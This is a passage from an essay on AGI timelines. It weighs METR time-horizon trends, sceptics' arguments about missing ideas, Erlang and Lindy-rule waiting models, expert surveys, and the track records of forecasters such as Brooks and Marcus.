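The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to February 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest.

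| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's November 2026 update it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had noted the tenfold rate after an earlier update and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a large share of computing power. It had not fallen by November. Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning, because pre-training began improving quickly in the same year and may have compensated.

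The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates. Opus 4.6's horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

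Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Much of the jump from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 was therefore easier than it looks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this finding is not a reason to discount the later growth.

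A more serious weakness is that the tasks are cleaner than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores all of them, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. 80,000 Hours estimates that in September the best models could handle tasks of only about three hours at an 80% success rate.

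Records of real work confirm that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But agents are improving at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success on tasks of four to eight hours reached 35% in October, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long.

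METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Models had to design tests that METR's researchers could use, and the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Opus 5.5 was still graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to say how fast models' judgement is improving.

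### What continued progress would show

If the time horizon keeps doubling, it will become very hard to argue that software work needs something AI systems lack. The trend would be weaker evidence that scaling supplied what was missing, because it combines the effects of larger models, new training methods and better tools. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of that ninetyfold increase must have come from reasoning training and other changes after pre-training, which a sceptic can count as new ideas. Marcus credits symbolic tools such as code interpreters for much of the more recent gains. But the methods of 2026 already include these changes and tools, so the gains don't show that those methods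 need another idea.

A direct test of whether current methods can gain a missing ability through scale would keep the method fixed, increase computing power tenfold several times, and measure the ability itself. For lasting learning, this might mean giving an agent the same job for six months and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end. If larger models improved more on the job, that would cast doubt on the sceptics' premise that more computing power is not enough. If several tenfold increases made no difference, that would be good evidence for it. The original ARC puzzles came close to such a test, and there the sceptics were right that larger pre-trained models would not be enough.

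A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. If chip production limits growth in computing power after 2028, progress could slow even if no idea is missing. To attribute the slowdown to current methods, sceptics would have to show that each tenfold increase in computing power produced less progress than before. Even then, Scott Alexander expects a new paradigm to resume the trend.

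## From a number of missing ideas to a number of years

If the sceptics are right that larger models won't be enough and AGI needs new ideas, the wait depends on how many ideas are missing and how long each takes to find. A complete theory of intelligence might show how many are missing, but nobody has one.

The number of abilities that current systems lack is a poor substitute for the number of missing ideas. One idea can fill several gaps, and filling the known gaps can expose unnoticed ones. The 2019 AI Impacts list had both problems. It included open-ended question answering, which chatbots learned without an idea specific to that ability, and it had no separate entry for learning after training.

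When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated the question in 2025, an audience member compared the debate to whack-a-mole. The sceptic names a shortcoming of LLMs, the optimist suggests a fix, and the sceptic names another. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Benson-Tilsen's opponent replied that researchers trying to build AGI can retry as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every problem. This is a good reason to expect success eventually, but it doesn't tell us how long the attempts would take. The opponent also argued that AI systems only need to become good enough to take over the search for fixes, which would affect the timing much more.

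### Why the lack of a visible obstacle proves little

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen criticises two common reasons for thinking that few or no ideas are missing. One is that the known obstacles have gone, so AGI could arrive at any time. He replies that even without obstacles, someone has to know how to build AGI, just as someone has to know how to build a bridge that holds weight.

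He grants that some things work without much understanding. Breeders improved animals long before anyone knew about genes, but they were choosing among animals that evolution had already optimised. AI developers have no such stock of minds to choose from. He also grants that if many people are looking for a missing idea, someone may well find it. But he says it is an accounting mistake to treat the idea as already found for that reason.

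The comparison with breeding is more favorable to current methods now than when Benson-Tilsen made it in 2023. A pre-trained model has absorbed a great deal from human writing, and DeepSeek got R1-Zero to reason by repeatedly reinforcing the attempts that worked, which is a bit like selective breeding. Benson-Tilsen could answer that an LLM has a much thinner stock of ideas than a person. He says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were tinkering with working copies of human brains.

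Other people think AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. Benson-Tilsen objects that the first working version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, but he thinks children's play draws on many more ideas. Continual learning is a current example. Cursor constantly retrains its autocomplete model, but that model is still far from an assistant who gets better at the whole job.

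Both criticisms seem right, but they don't show that many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen himself says he doesn't hold very strongly that any are.

The field's record gives optimists a better argument. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that nobody knows whether obstacles remain, but argues that researchers are good at overcoming them. For decades computers could barely tell a cat from a car, until a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier programs in 2012. AI systems struggled to talk coherently in 2019, and GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In July 2025 the supplement listed long-term memory and consistent planning, as in the video game Pokémon, as examples of remaining weaknesses. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games,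 although AI systems still lack lasting memory.

These examples show how fast a problem can be solved once someone has the right method, but they are weaker evidence of how long the method takes to find. In 1966, researchers at MIT hoped to make a good start on computer vision in a summer project, 46 years before AlexNet. Nineteen years passed between the defeat of the world chess champion and AlphaGo's victory. The examples also include only problems that have been solved. Still, the field is much bigger now. By the supplement's count, the number of research teams grew sixfold between 2012 and 2025, and private investment grew more than twentyfold.

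### Several breakthroughs in a row

Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait as a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a fixed number of random events to happen one after another. Suppose AGI needs *k* breakthroughs, each can begin only after the last, and each takes *m* years on average, with the same chance of success in every year of searching. The chance of having all of them within *t* years is

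P = 1 − e⁻ˣ × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!), where *x* = *t*/*m*.

Eight years is a reasonable starting value for *m*, because the field has had two very large advances, deep learning and the transformer, in about 16 years. Over ten years, *x* is then 1.25. The chance of no breakthrough in that time is 28.7%, the chance of exactly one is 35.8%, and the chance of exactly two is 22.4%. If AGI needs three, the chance of having too few after ten years is the sum of these, about 87%, and the chance of having enough is about 13%.

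| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 16 years | 36% | 71% |
| 3 | 24 years | 13% | 46% |
| 5 | 40 years | 1% | 11% |

The mixture is needed because nobody knows *k*. Someone who thinks one and three are equally likely should average their ten-year probabilities, 71% and 13%, which gives 42%. Someone sure the number is two should say 36%, although both expect two breakthroughs on average.

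The effect is stronger when the possibilities are further apart. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI needs one more idea and an 80% chance that it needs five. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 15%, and about 95% of that comes from the case where only one idea is missing. A person can therefore think that AGI is probably decades away and still have to take the next ten years seriously. If there is some chance that no idea is missing, the near-term probability is higher.

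The answer also depends on whether the breakthroughs have to come in order. If researchers could look for all three at once, the chance of having them within ten years would be 36% instead of 13%. The history of reasoning models supports both views. Scoring a model's chains of reasoning helps little until the model can sometimes reason its way to a right answer, so that step required capable LLMs first. But reinforcement learning already existed when LLMs arrived, so researchers didn't have to invent it then. Some of the ideas that AGI needs may likewise exist already.

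### Benson-Tilsen's forecast

In July 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. By AGI he means something that could change the world as much as humanity has, by working out how to work things out. This is a higher bar than matching a capable person at intellectual tasks. He calls the numbers guesses and says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

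Two breakthroughs averaging 31 years each would roughly reproduce his figures, with a 6% chance in the first twelve and a half years and a median of 52 years. Seven breakthroughs averaging eight years each would give nearly the same median, but only about a 0.1% chance in that initial period. His near-term figure is higher than 0.1% partly because he allowed for the possibility that his whole picture is wrong. He would also adjust the model for the number of people doing original research, since faster discovery would shorten every wait, but he says he can't predict that number.

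His forecast predates the mathematical results of 2026, but some of his later remarks help show how much those results should change it. When a reader asked him what AGI could do that AI systems would not do soon, his examples included coming up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the LLMs of the time with a 300th of the training data. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a step towards the first of these. It falls short of a steady supply of new concepts, but it is a good reason to raise the probability he gave to AGI arriving in the next decade.

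### How closely AGI would be related to LLMs

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates much shorter waits by considering how different AGI would have to be from an LLM. He treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI would share with current chatbots. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not to be an LLM. On that view, the field needs an alternative to the transformer, which might take an advance about as large as the transformer itself. If AGI branches off further back, the advance might have to be as large as deep learning.

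To estimate how long such an advance would take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Here the thing that lasts is the period without another advance of the same size. If that period has lasted *a* years so far, the chance that it will last more than *t* years longer is

P(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than three years for its equal is 9/12, or 75%. The chance of finding one is therefore 25% within three years and 50% within nine.

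| Last advance of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the same formula gives the rest. The multilayer perceptron is an early neural network with several layers. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years. Needing a new paradigm is therefore no reason to assume that AGI is indefinitely far away.

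That conclusion follows from his figures, but so do the values in the last column. Anyone who accepts a 25% chance within three years on this basis should also accept a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The distribution's tail is so long that the average wait is infinite.

The estimate depends even more on which earlier idea is chosen as the ancestor. Benson-Tilsen's examples of significant ideas include gradient descent (Augustin-Louis Cauchy, 1847) and universal computation (Turing, 1936). If AGI needs another idea of that size, the relevant age is many decades, and Alexander's method supports a long wait.

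### Whether the Lindy rule applies

Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields also gain researchers, and that in practice the time between advances stays roughly constant. But if advances came at a known, constant rate of one every nine years, the waiting time would have no long tail, with a 28% chance of an advance within three years and only about a 0.01% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

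*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the long tail comes back if the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose large advances come on average either every 5 years or every 50, and both are equally plausible at first. After nine years without an advance, the slow rate is about five times as likely as the fast one. The chance of an advance in the next year has fallen from 10% to 5%, although the true rate never changed. Alexander's formula results from giving every possible rate equal weight at the start. It therefore describes the wait for a single breakthrough in Benson-Tilsen's model when the average wait is unknown.

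The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same formula famous by applying it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. He argued that if we observe something at no special moment in its life, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of that life and so will last at least as long again. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, answers that this works only while we don't know the thing's age. Once we know it, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last, which is why nobody gives a 90-year-old even odds of reaching 180.

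Caves concludes that the formula suits only cases with no identifiable time scale. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, and got a 10% chance that they would win by 2005. An average club has roughly a one-in-30 chance each year, which would have put the figure at 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One victory is little evidence, but a known rate is clearly a better guide than the formula when one is available.

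AI also has a track record, though a short one. Alexander lists two advances of the relevant size since 1967, or one every 30 years, which would give about a 10% chance of another within three years. Counting from 2010 gives one every eight years and a 31% chance, but this overstates the rate because the count begins with a success. Alexander's estimate of 25% lies between the two and seems a fair guess at the chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years.

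The estimate is less convincing for AGI, because the next large advance may not be the one AGI needs. If one in three such advances would be enough for AGI, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is the right one is about 8%. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about "we just need X".

Alexander also has to allow for the time between inventing a method and getting the most out of it. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. That is plausible if the new method runs well on existing chips. He adds that if LLMs stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying alternatives researchers have already proposed, and progress will then resume. This assumes that one of the alternatives works, and LeCun's JEPA, for example, is still unproven.

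### Multiplying the odds of ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were far more sceptical in 2023, when they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step, to happen by 2043 | Probability |
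|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause too much delay | 90% |
| Wars don't cause too much delay | 70% |
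| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% |
| Depressions don't cause too much delay | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The multiplication is valid, because the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. But people find it hard to judge that conditional chance. *Multiple stage fallacy* discusses the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. If Trump had passed the first four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, so his chances in the last two should have been well above 50%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's general point that a forecaster has to judge each stage on the assumption that every earlier stage went through.

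Suppose AGI needs five steps, and the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 10% chance at each. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. The correct answer is 30%, because success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is easy, so the later steps are likely to succeed too. The same error can arise in Benson-Tilsen's model. If three breakthroughs will take an average of either 4 years each or 12 years each, with equal probability, the chance of all three within ten years is 25%. Using the eight-year average instead gives 13%.

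Dividing an event into more steps also tends to lower its estimated probability, though it shouldn't if the probability of every step is right. An event with a 70% chance can be divided into ten steps with a 96.5% chance each. But few forecasters like to give probabilities that high, and ten steps at 90% each give only 35%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about these dangers. They say their 46% for chips and power would be much lower if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps. A better objection to their list is that success at one step can make up for a shortfall at another. A very efficient algorithm would need fewer chips, and a very capable one could work with worse robots. A forecast that requires success at every step, each with its own fixed standard, leaves out these routes.

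Their result also gives little support to the claim that the missing ideas will take a long time. Only the first two steps are mainly about ideas, and together they have a 24% chance. The other eight, which concern costs, robots, factories and disasters, reduce that figure by a factor of 60. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought someone would probably find the algorithms by 2043.

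## What experts estimate and how earlier predictions fared

Every calculation of this kind starts from someone's guess at a rate or a probability. Surveys show what AI researchers guess, and the accuracy of earlier predictions gives some idea of how much to trust those guesses.

### Why survey dates differ by decades

Sceptics most often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. More than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

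The 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third also answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is roughly 120 people.

The question also had no date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" because AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to find that idea within five years. The report came out three months after OpenAI released o1, so some respondents may not have counted training models to reason among "current approaches".

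AI Impacts has asked for dates. It surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these years for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do all tasks | Machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
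| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In both columns, "can do" means better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the dates for every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. They should be nearly the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a specific job, such as nursery teaching, will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task".

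Even asking the same question in reverse changed the estimates substantially. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years.

The 2047 date also depends on how the answers are combined. It is the year in which the average of everyone's probabilities reaches 50%. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for some year, the average is 50%, but the middle person thinks AGI will probably take longer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that using the median instead changes the results a lot, though its author has very little confidence that the median would be better.

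Respondents' expectations about particular abilities also don't easily explain the 13-year drop after ChatGPT appeared. The expected dates for 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Much of the drop may reflect a change of mood. Over a longer period, the expected dates in these surveys have been fairly steady, so the remaining time has shortened. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a 2012–2013 poll in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050.

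### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave in April and May to questions about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. This is much harder than matching a capable person.

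The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. It would be easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' other answers imply that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

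The institute itself misworded a result from its first survey. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid progress" scenario had best matched events up to 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and still think it has almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

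It also matters who counts as an expert. Of the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Computer scientists also disagree among themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The companies' researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

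### What individual researchers expect

| Person | Date of estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | "Minimal AGI", which can do the thinking people typically can |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people |
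| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years | Any economically valuable task |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | Median of about 2045 | All work that people can do remotely |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | Not by the end of 2027 | At least eight of ten listed tasks |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Human-level AI |

Sutskever, Karpathy and Erdil, an economist of AI who co-founded Mechanize, gave their estimates in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hassabis have both moved towards earlier dates this year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists Hassabis's estimate as about a 50% chance by 2030 and Karpathy's as about a decade. The other estimates are from before this autumn's mathematical proofs, so these people may have changed their minds since.

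According to the scorecard, expert medians have also fallen from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. The earlier figure seems to come from AI Impacts' survey of researchers and the later one from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, so part of the fall comes from a change in forecasters and definition.

Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy and LeCun all think AGI needs, or may need, something that current systems lack, yet none of their central estimates is longer than 20 years. They accept much of the sceptical argument but reject its last premise, that new ideas of this kind take a long time. *AGI Forecasting* quotes LeCun, the most cautious of the four on this point, as telling Time that progress "almost always takes longer" than people predict.

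### The optimists' record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

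These two predictions failed for different reasons. Simon was wrong about what his methods could achieve. Hinton was closer to being right about the methods, but he treated reading scans as a radiologist's whole job, which also includes talking to other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for mistakes. Simon's failure is therefore better evidence that researchers overestimate their own methods. It is weak evidence about LLMs, because we can't infer what a neural network can learn from his mistakes about symbolic programs.

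Other optimists have not had to keep pushing their forecasts back. Around 2010, Legg gave 2028 as the average of his distribution for human-level AI, and he has hardly changed it since. We don't yet know whether he is right.

Some optimists have also forecast well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. The same group gave 2030 as its median for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One year of accurate forecasts shows that people with short timelines don't always exaggerate, but it isn't enough to show that the 2030 date is right.

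### Brooks and the hundreds of years

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the best-documented record among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He judges new technologies by how much of them already exists. Electric cars could draw on a century of work on brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers, so he thought they would be easy to build. But he didn't expect them to reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to a hyperloop, so he ruled out a commercial passenger service before 2050.

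Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is mostly fair, since the last hyperloop company has closed and no robot can yet help an elderly person wash and get into bed. By the middle of the year, he was confident enough to score some predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

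But most of these predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction counts as correct whether the event happens a year later or never, so it can show that Brooks recognises hype but not that he knows how long things take. He also scores himself, sometimes generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as that thing, although they are a form of deep learning. In January 2023 he wrote that their "novelty will wear off", as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*.

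Brooks's record so far also provides little evidence about AGI, because his boldest AI predictions have later dates. He expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse's before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

Brooks bases his view that human-level AI will take hundreds of years on a separate argument, a comparison with other hard problems in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later. People have said for more than 60 years that fusion power is 40 years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, and in 2018 nobody would even guess how long it would take to settle whether P equals NP. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than detecting gravitational waves, achieving fusion power or developing chemistry.

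These cases show that some problems take a very long time, but Brooks chose them for that reason. Someone looking for fast cases could cite the genetic code, which biologists fully deciphered within 13 years of discovering the structure of DNA. To estimate the wait for AGI, we would need a list of problems chosen without knowing how long each one took. One of Brooks's examples, P versus NP, may also be settled soon. thezvi reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets that someone will settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, though he calls this an overreaction.

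Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares deep learning to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never reach the Moon, so somebody has to invent the rocket. The analogy illustrates well why progress with one method may not lead to the goal, but it doesn't support a wait of centuries. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and people walked on the Moon 43 years after that. Brooks would answer that we don't know how far away human-level intelligence is, which is true, but that means it could be near as well as far.

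His later figures make hundreds of years look even less likely. In August 2026, Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. At that rate, a wait of 200 years would require 10 to 20 such ideas, each depending on the one before. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different". People often do make that mistake, but AI systems can now do some of the research on their own successors, which aeroplanes and railways couldn't do.

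### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus made his scepticism easier to test in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests for AI: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. Passing any three would have counted as AGI. Only the cooking test requires a body, so Marcus could lose on these terms even if robots still couldn't pass it. Musk never took the bet.

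In December 2024 he made a different bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps the tests on films, novels, code and proofs, and adds writing accurate biographies, writing sound legal briefs and learning new video games within hours. The remaining three are to produce, with little or no human help, books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage can therefore win only if AI can do at least one of those three.

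Progress in 2026 has been uneven across this list. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games come close to the video-game test, although ARC's games are simpler than commercial ones. The Lean version of the Riemann proof shows great ability to write formal proofs, but the test requires AI to translate arbitrary proofs reliably. The judges may have to decide whether a theorem can count as a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Marcus could still win the bet comfortably, but largely because the tests require high reliability and include three prize-level tasks, which very few people could do.

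His record outside the bets is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and R&D World notes that the model met considerable backlash at launch. But disappointment with one product was a poor guide to the following year, when AI systems learned to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### Forecasts of a proof

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have mostly been too slow. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 short-term questions, on subjects from AI to pandemics. In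 the late summer of 2025, the median expert in the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about 14 months later.

A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in 2035. In July they had expected it in the 2040s. If the chance is the same every week and reaches 50% after nine years, the chance in any one week is about one in 700. thezvi points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than their forecasts showed. They also didn't know that Alpöge and Claude had been working on the problem for weeks. As more research happens inside companies, public forecasts will often lag behind what a few people already know.

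Some people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and won $200. In July 2026 someone called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day the Lean groups certified the proof. But the same post has Gödel's theorem falling the following February, which is a reason not to trust Myk's other dates. A single success or failure is weak evidence of a person's judgement, but a long list of forecasts is much stronger evidence, provided that the person gave probabilities and somebody else does the scoring.

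The errors also differ by subject. People have tended to expect driverless cars, home robots and changes in medical jobs too early, and mathematical results too late. A good record in one area therefore doesn't make a forecaster reliable in another. Brooks has earned some trust on how slowly home robots and driverless cars spread, but little on how soon a new idea in machine learning will arrive.

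A forecast can also be wrong when the argument behind it is right. Terence Tao seems to have been right that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics or a new connection between areas, but the date he suggested in October, "maybe 2050", was about 24 years too late.

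## How long a crash programme would need

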